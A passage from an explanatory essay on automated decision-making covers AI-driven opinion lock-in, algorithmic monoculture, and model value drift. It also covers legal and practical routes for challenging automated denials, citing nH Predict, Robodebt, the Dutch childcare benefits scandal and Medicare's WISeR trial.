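If the result is below 1, the echo shrinks with every cycle and new measurements gradually correct the error. If it is above 1, the echo grows until no new measurement can outweigh it. The users become increasingly certain of a value that depends on random errors in their earliest measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users then have zero chance of settling on the true value.

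| Users (N − 1) | λ₁ | λ₂ | Product | Where the users end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 | At the true value |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | At the true value, but overconfident on the way |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.1 | At a false value |

With 101 members and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so the users still reach the truth. If either trust level were slightly higher, they would not reach it.

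λ₁ would probably fall as the number of users grew, so a chatbot with millions of users may not cross the threshold as easily as its size suggests. A language model that averaged its users would give each of them a weight of 1 ÷ (N − 1), and the product would then equal λ₂. In that case the group would go wrong only if users trusted the language model more than themselves. The mathematics also leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking, and anything the language model learns from other sources.

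The team then ran a simulation with opinions in place of numbers. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people started with views taken from Reddit debates, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's views and issued a summary, and the people revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, the people's views ended up close together, near one end of the scale. Some of this agreement may come from the model's biases, since the same model played every part. The people also received no new evidence during the simulation.

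To study real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through a third-party website. They extracted the ideas in the users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related topics, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. Their main analysis covered only ideas related to morality, politics or religion.

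The diversity of these ideas fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, perhaps because people were finding more varied uses for that model. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the website switched model versions. Other measures mostly agreed, but one pointed upward for the last version of GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the heaviest users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, though only two results were statistically significant.

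Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. People's chatbot messages are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since a student, for example, may stop asking about religion when she finishes her essay without having changed her mind about it.

### From a measurable number to a moral view

The proof applies to beliefs about a number that has a true value and that people can measure, such as how many of the clinic's patients with a score of 57 turn out to need help. No one can measure how many false alarms one missed patient is worth. The proof therefore cannot show that a population has settled on the wrong answer to a moral question, or that people would find the right one if they trusted the language model less.

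Double counting can still happen with moral views. A nurse who reads in a language model's answer that most people would accept four false alarms to avoid missing one patient may take this as support for her own opinion, even though the model learned it from people like her. People could grow more alike and more certain in this way whether or not the question has a true answer. Moral views may be more vulnerable to this than factual ones, because no daily measurement corrects them. Nurses learn from their patients, but two nurses can draw opposite lessons from the same patient.

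On the other hand, people may trust a chatbot about drug doses but ignore it about when to stop treatment. They also argue with one another, which the mathematics omits. And a population can converge for good reasons, as when almost everyone came to agree that slavery is wrong. So a loss of diversity is a reason to look for lock-in but doesn't prove it. Lock-in also requires that people can no longer change course after hearing a good case against the shared view.

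Researchers may also run out of comparison groups that chatbots have not influenced. Developers can keep text from before chatbots existed, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that this text cannot restore the independence of people whose behaviour chatbots have already influenced. The same article acknowledges that most studies so far measure whether people use AI for advice, or say they would, rather than how much they rely on it in important decisions.

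### The same refusal everywhere

A shared model can cause harm without changing anyone's opinions. Suppose three insurers each refuse 20% of requests for a treatment. If they decide independently, a patient's chance of three refusals is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use the same model in the same way, they will all refuse the same patients, and the chance is 20%. Researchers use the term **algorithmic monoculture** when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar software.

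The best evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used software from one company, pymetrics. The software, which did not use language models, compared how applicants played online games with how the employer's current staff played them. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the software advised against 4% for all ten, which is more than chance would produce given the rejection rate for each job.

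The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and each applicant passed at least 52. But even if they had applied more widely than they did, applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found no excess of applicants whom everyone rejected. The contrast is weaker than it appears, because the experiment's designers made the applications about equally attractive. Real applicants differ more, so ten independent employers may well reject the same weak candidate.

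Using different suppliers may help only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a simulation in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, and the share was higher when all the firms used the same model. The clinical cases are more hopeful, since Chandak and colleagues found that values did not vary significantly more or less among the 12 models than among the doctors. But a patient normally deals with only the model the hospital has bought. Patients who dislike one doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion, though that helps much less if both doctors consult the same model.

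In reply to the worry about exclusion, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. This argument holds for donor livers, because a liver that one patient doesn't get goes to another. It doesn't hold for prior authorization, because insurers have no fixed number of approvals and could all become stricter together. Even when the number of places is fixed, it matters who misses out, and one shared algorithm is far more likely to be biased against a particular group than 90 separate algorithms are to share that bias.

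### Whether frequent replacement prevents lock-in

Suppliers replace language models within months, whereas the American poverty line has lasted since the 1960s, so a model's values might seem too short-lived to become locked in.

Some models' values have changed quickly. In *Value Portrait* (2025), Mistral Small's benevolence score rose from −0.22 to 0.92 between two versions, although three versions of GPT-4o differed little. Values can also change while the model's name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias in moral judgements halved in seven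 weeks, while another stayed the same to three decimal places. The model's recorded identifier had not changed, and the researchers found no notice from the supplier.

So a particular judgement may well be short-lived. But nobody responsible for the clinic's programme decided to make an unannounced change to the model, so it is not a revision, and it could just as easily undo one. Suppose a patients' group persuades the clinic to instruct the model not to count missed appointments against anyone. A later version may follow that instruction less closely, and the group, if it noticed at all, would have to win the argument again.

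Other features seem to persist across model versions. The kidney study and the clinical study tested different generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in both studies the models gave firm, consistent answers to questions that divide people. Training on averaged preferences is a plausible cause, though neither study tested it.

The clinic also keeps its instructions, contracts and old records when the model changes, and those records still contain little about the patients whom earlier systems turned away.

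Some stability is welcome. A clinic, for example, would not want a new version of its model to be less honest than the last. Kazeev and Phan want developers to hold every model to fixed standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to leave room for legitimate disagreement about values above that minimum.

### Testing for a change

The clinic can check for changes with a fixed set of cases. It might write 50 short patient histories, including some that its own nurses disagree about, and give them to the model every month and after each announced update. Some of the histories should be identical except for one fact. Gandhi and Balas (2026) used this method in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*. They had an OpenAI model make 30,618 choices between patients with the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, and varied eight demographic and social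 attributes. The clinic should also repeat some histories in each language its patients use.

A few answers will change even when the model has not, so the clinic first needs to know the normal rate. Published rates vary a good deal:

| What the researchers repeated | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Questions to the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a study that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites | 2.8% and 7.0% |
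| The original clinical cases of Chandak and colleagues, with three models | 3% |
| Identical prompts to Claude models, two to four weeks apart, in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* | 1.2% to 2.5% |
| Identical prompts to a GPT model, days apart, in the same study | 14.4% |

If 3% of answers normally change, the clinic should expect one or two changes in 50 cases. Six or more would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests, as long as a change in one case doesn't make a change in another more likely. Six changes would justify a closer look, especially if they all went against the same kind of patient. Fifty cases are too few to detect small shifts, so a large hospital should use more.

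The clinic can also ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model. Gandhi and Balas tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", which is a general label rather than a dated version, so a hospital that uses the same label later may get a different model. Even with a fixed version, the clinic would need to repeat its tests, because the model whose bias halved in seven weeks was nominally fixed.

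## Challenging a single decision

Monthly tests of a model may help the clinic, but the woman who scored 57 needs a nurse now. To get a second look at her own case, she needs five things, roughly in this order:

1. notice that software played a part in the decision
2. reasons specific enough for her to answer
3. access to the data about her, so that she can correct mistakes
4. a reviewer with the power to decide otherwise
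5. an answer that comes soon enough to help her

### Notice, reasons and data

People can't appeal against a score they have never heard of. Caputo adds that they must also be able to tell who is responsible for an official decision, because otherwise nobody can properly review it. At the clinic, nobody knows who chose the cutoff, so even a patient who had learned her score would not know whom to ask.

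Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses health data.

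The word "solely" looked like a large loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer proposed. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed it in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a supplier that scores patients might be making automated decisions if a clinic nearly always follows its scores.

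In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in terms an ordinary person can understand, of which personal data were used to produce the result and how. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but providing a copy of the formula is not. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

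That kind of explanation would help the woman at the clinic. Suppose the clinic told her that she scored 57 because she came twice last year, and that five visits would have given her 63. She could reply that she stopped coming when her husband died, or that the clinic had failed to record a visit. She might also object that people who need help often miss appointments. A letter saying only that she did not meet the criteria would not show her which facts or assumptions to challenge.

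Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a seriously harmful decision on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if the decision wasn't solely automated. The list includes the triage of emergency patients, public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to reconsider the decision. Much diagnostic software is high-risk under a separate part of the Act, as a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover it.

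The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force that July postponed the requirements for systems on the list to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so lawyers could dispute when it applies, but a patient probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

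### A reviewer who can decide otherwise

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use software to help assess whether a treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on those grounds. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and can't rely only on data about groups. However, federal rules largely override state ones for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare.

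Having a licensed doctor decide a claim does not guarantee a real review. Plaintiffs suing the insurer Cigna allege that one of its systems let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

Reviewers with more time can still follow bad advice, a tendency researchers call **automation bias**. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced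 group 46%.

Explanations may not help reviewers much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without advice, and advice from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example overdiagnosed pneumonia in people aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding images that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model reduced this loss only to 9.1 points.

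*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with a total of 2,854 people. The experiments found no sign that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice, so the problem of deferring to advice may not be specific to machines. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with civil servants shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, didn't show that pattern.

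Some reviewers catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), describes a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was incorrect, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed a mismatch because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. A radiologist looking at the same image as the software has less information to check its result against.

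The design of the review also affects whether people accept a system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. They all accepted wrong advice less often than participants who saw it at once with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. Deciding first can also make people less likely to accept correct advice. *Who Goes First?*, a study of only 19 veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), found that those who recorded a reading before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

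A clinic could ask its reviewer to read the patient's own account and write down a provisional decision before looking at the software's score. It should also check how often reviewers are right when they overrule the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

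### What happens to 1,000 denials

Almost everyone in a Medicare Advantage plan needs prior authorization for some treatments. Since January 2026 insurers have had to answer standard requests within seven days instead of 14, and to give a specific reason for each denial. Most answers already came much sooner. An appeal to the insurer can take up to 30 days, or 72 hours if it is urgent. A standard appeal would probably take too long for a hospital patient who needs a place in a nursing facility this week.

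The health policy organisation KFF has the fullest figures on appeals, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

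In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests, with a median response time of about one day, according to MedCity News' *KFF* (2026). That figure covers only a group of large insurers and excludes urgent requests, so it doesn't show that denials rose from 7.7%. Individual insurers now also publish appeal figures. For non-urgent requests in 2025, Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials, 152 appeals and 147 approvals on appeal.

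Denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, which help people recover after a hospital stay, have a higher appeal rate. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reviewed 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of these denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

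The table shows what each set of figures means for 1,000 denials:

| Type of denial | Appealed | Reversed | Upheld | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 22 | 885 |
| Nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 180 | 171 | 9 | 820 |
| Select Health, non-urgent, 2025 | 62 | 60 | 2 | 938 |
| Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 984 |

In 2024, about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials, or 885 of every 1,000, were not formally reconsidered. Some of the patients may have got the treatment anyway, for example because a doctor sent a new request with better documents. Others will have paid for it themselves or gone without.

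### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and they probably choose the ones they expect to win, so the 80.7% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends a test result that was missing from the first request, in which case the denial may have been reasonable at the time.

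A short calculation shows how little the appeal figures reveal on their own. Suppose that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, and let x be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Then:

share of all denials that were wrong = (0.115 × 0.807) + (0.885 × x)

The 80.7% success rate on appeal is compatible with the share of all denials that were wrong being anywhere from about 9%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to about 98%, if all of them were.

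To narrow that range, someone has to examine denials whether or not anyone appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, excluding those that didn't fit the study. Medical coding experts compared each request with Medicare's coverage rules. When the question was clinical, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the study counted a treatment as necessary.

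They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. That is far below the success rate on appeal, which had been about 75% in 2014–2016 for denials of treatment and payment together. However, 13% is still more than appeals were correcting. In 2018 insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or about 57 in every 1,000. If 130 in every 1,000 met the rules, appeals would have left at least 73 of them in place. (This combines figures from two different years, and insurers sometimes correct a mistake without an appeal, so the number is only a rough guide.)

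The 13% estimate also has limits. The sample was small, the reviewers saw only the records that insurers supplied, and insurers may use some clinical criteria beyond Medicare's rules. In several cases OIG could not tell whether the government would have allowed the denial.

Appeal success rates vary widely by type of care. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association, compared with 95% for nursing facilities. The insurer decides the first appeal, so a low rate might mean that its first decisions were sound or that it repeated its mistakes. An independent contractor reviews the appeals that insurers reject.

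### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known legal challenge to automated denials, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023 in a Minnesota federal court. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at the age of 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need.

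The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors. Their complaint, as quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, also alleges that the company knew the tool had a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. As HEALTH CARE un-covered points out, the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, so it has the same weakness as the 80.7% figure. The newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

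UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, called it a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that description alone would not decide a case in Europe, because the court there would also consider how strongly staff relied on the prediction.

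No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because it had told members in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the plaintiffs win, the court could find that a promised human decision didn't happen without deciding whether a predicted number of days is a fair limit on care.

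In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, why the company built it and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to produce records of its internal AI Review Board and of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. But it did not have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because the magistrate judge was not persuaded that these were relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn who designed the tool and for what purpose without seeing how it calculated a particular number of days.

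The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but other practices may have changed too. The 13% estimate can't show whether nH Predict caused the increase, because the sample dates from June 2019 and UnitedHealth maintains that it didn't use the tool until that July.

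In a more recent review by HHS OIG, naviHealth handled half of the requests for admission to nursing facilities and denied 14% of those, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they decided themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal, and UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These reversal rates are strong grounds for doubting the first decisions. But they concern admission, and Lokken's case is about how long coverage lasted afterwards, so they don't test nH Predict's forecasts.

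The lawsuit is still far from a verdict. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the company should have raised it much earlier (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). A lawsuit this slow may win compensation, but it can't get a patient more days of care when they need them.

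### What a successful appeal leaves in place

In one case in HHS OIG's 2019 sample, doctors had found a 1.5 cm growth on a patient's adrenal gland, and eight months later the patient needed a follow-up MRI scan. The insurer refused because its own criteria required a year's wait for growths smaller than 2 cm. Medicare's rules contain no such limit, and the reviewing doctors judged that the patient needed the scan to find out whether the growth was cancer. The insurer reversed the denial on appeal, but unless someone also changed the criteria, the next patient with a growth of that size would get the same refusal.

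Another insurer in the sample refused a $108 bill because its system had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist. When the inspector general asked about the case, the insurer could have simply paid the bill. Instead, it found the fault, estimated that it might have affected 163 other payment requests, and began work on a fix.

The published figures do little to help anyone find such faults. They combine all medical services, and insurers don't have to publish their reasons for denials, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* notes. The reasons insurers now give patients are therefore scattered across millions of letters. Federal officials are testing more detailed data collection in 2026 and expect to extend it to all plans in 2027. Another rule would have made insurers study how prior authorization affects people with certain social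 disadvantages, but the Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

For every appeal, an institution can record which rule or setting produced the decision and what the reviewer changed, then send the totals to a named person who can alter the rule. If an insurer reversed nine out of ten appeals against the one-year wait, the person responsible for that criterion would have good reason to reconsider it. The institution should also include a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, because the totals would otherwise leave out people who are too ill or confused to appeal.

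## Challenging the rule behind the decisions

To remove a rule like the insurer's one-year wait for a follow-up scan, someone has to challenge the rule itself. A court can strike it down, an auditor can criticise it, a legislature can replace it, and a public inquiry can establish who knew it was wrong. Often someone has to request records first to find out what the rule is.

A successful challenge may change the moral assumption in a rule, or it may change only the procedure around the rule, such as how an agency adopts it or how clearly the agency explains a refusal.

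### Home-care hours in Idaho and Arkansas

In 2011 many Idaho adults with developmental disabilities learned by letter that the state had cut their Medicaid care budgets. The letters didn't explain why. An assessor had recorded what each person could and couldn't do, and a spreadsheet had used a formula based on past spending to turn those records into a budget. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked for the formula, the state refused and called it a trade secret.

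The ACLU sued in January 2012, and the court made the state hand over the formula. Officials had thrown away about two-thirds of their records before fitting it, because of typing errors and entries that made no sense. Their own tests had also found unexplained differences between parts of the state. The formula rested on the moral assumption that past spending on other people shows how much help a person needs, and the state had estimated that spending badly.

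In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the tool was so unreliable that it took benefits away arbitrarily, violating the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. He required the state to use a sound method but didn't decide how much help anyone should get. Earlier orders had protected people's budgets during the lawsuit. In a 2017 settlement covering about 4,000 people, the state promised to develop a better tool, but it was still working on one several years later.

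Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed each week. The state then gave that decision to an algorithm, which used an assessor's answers to place each person in one of about two dozen categories, each with its own number of hours. Some people gained hours, but Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who visited her could no longer change that.

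Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented people who had lost hours, found several mistakes once it could examine the system. A software company had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and another error gave the wrong hours to hundreds of people with cerebral palsy. One assessor had recorded no foot problems for a man because he had no foot. Those were faults in the software and in how people filled in the forms, but state officials had made the larger choice to treat everyone in a category as needing the same hours and to stop nurses from making exceptions.

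In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, ended the algorithm's use on procedural grounds. He ruled that the agency had broken the law on adopting rules because it had not properly told the public about the change or invited comments. The agency soon tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too. In 2019 it introduced a different method, which still calculated hours of care from a standard assessment. People who had lost hours could get more help from then on, but a court order could not make up for the meals and baths they had already missed.

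The ruling was still valuable because it stopped the cuts and required the agency to explain its next method publicly before using it. But an agency that loses on these grounds can often adopt much the same rule again by following the required procedure.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The software divided that sum evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the person didn't explain the difference, the government treated the average as proof of a debt.

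A casual worker could easily fall into this trap. Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits during that time. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, reports no income and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in all. Under simplified rules, she may earn A$100 a fortnight before losing any benefit, and then loses 50 cents for each extra dollar.

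average income = (13 × 2,000) ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

benefit she should lose = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

supposed debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but the government asks her to repay nine-tenths of her benefits. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, the same calculation would have been correct. Averaging works for people with steady wages, which many people on unemployment benefits don't have.

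Before the scheme, staff had treated similar matches as a reason to investigate, and might ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the government left that work to the person who received the letter, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, since it only involved dividing by 26. The harm came about because ministers and officials decided to count an average as evidence, make people disprove it and remove the staff who would have checked it. The law supported the fruit picker's case, because it required the government to use her income in each fortnight.

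Officials had reason to know this from the start. In late 2014 lawyers in the social services department had advised that averaging probably didn't fit the legislation. After Christmas 2016 newspapers reported many complaints. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, decided that an average could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in several more cases. The government didn't challenge his decisions in court, where it might have lost publicly. It accepted the results for those people and kept using averages for everyone else.

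The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The report led to clearer letters and better phone support, but it didn't settle whether averaging was lawful. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

Two test cases reached the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the government recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. In the second, the government admitted in November 2019 that Deanna Amato's debt had no proper basis, and the court made orders to that effect. The government had stopped relying on averages alone a few days earlier, about five years after the first legal warning.

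A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people, established the scale of the scheme. The government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It refunded the money, dropped the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a settlement that the court approved in 2021. The royal commission's report called the scheme "crude and cruel" in July 2023, long after it had ended. But documents the commission uncovered helped the claimants' lawyers reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

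This is the clearest case of a challenge to the assumption itself. Once the government had conceded that an average doesn't prove a debt, it couldn't save the scheme by holding a consultation or rewriting the letters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks the details later. For years, if parents couldn't show they had paid their full share, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back.

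Suppose that a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the state pays 90% of it. A mother receives €9,000 but has receipts for only €9,500. Under a proportional rule, she would be entitled to 90% of €9,500, or €8,550, and would repay €450. Under the strict rule, she has to repay all €9,000. Officials also decided that many parents in her position had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and so refused them an ordinary repayment plan. The assumption was that a small error shows dishonesty, or at least that it is better to ruin an honest family than to let a dishonest one keep some of the money.

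Officials used software to help choose whom to check. From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and for some years a foreign nationality could raise it. High-scoring applications went to an official, who could stop the payments but usually didn't know why the score was high. The model helps explain why the checks fell so heavily on people with a migrant background, but it didn't determine how much they had to repay. Officials had derived the strict repayment rule from the childcare legislation, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, repeatedly upheld it. Parliament had also demanded tougher action against benefit fraud, especially after a 2013 scandal about Bulgarian gangs.

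In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report criticizing the treatment of more than 200 families who had lost their benefits when officials suspected one childminding agency of fraud. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, had advised compensating the families earlier that year, but her superiors ignored her. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists followed the story. When some parents asked for their own files in 2019, officials sent them many pages of blacked-out text.

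In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that officials could reduce a repayment in proportion to the error. Parliament had not changed the relevant words of the law, so officials and judges had chosen the strict rule. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law that summer, 18 years after Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses for automated systems.

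A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state offered each wrongly treated parent at least €30,000 and has accepted more than 40,000 claims. Some families had already lost their homes or jobs. Assessing each family's losses has taken years, and many parents have complained that they must prove their case to the state again.

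The court's ruling and the hardship clause changed the assumption about errors, while the finding on nationality changed the assumption about which families deserve suspicion. A campaign against the risk model alone would have spread the checks more fairly, but the families caught would still have faced the same enormous bills.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

A challenge to a much newer rule is under way in the United States. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last six years. It requires prior authorization for 13 services in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required it before. The services include steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, considers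 them prone to fraud or waste. Six companies review the requests with the help of AI.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how a request moves through the programme:

1. A doctor asks for approval, or treats the patient without asking and sends Medicare the bill.
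2. If the doctor asks first, the company either approves the request provisionally, in which case Medicare will generally pay, or refuses it.
3. If the doctor doesn't ask, the company examines the patient's records before Medicare pays.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can send the request again as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor who goes ahead anyway can appeal when Medicare refuses to pay.

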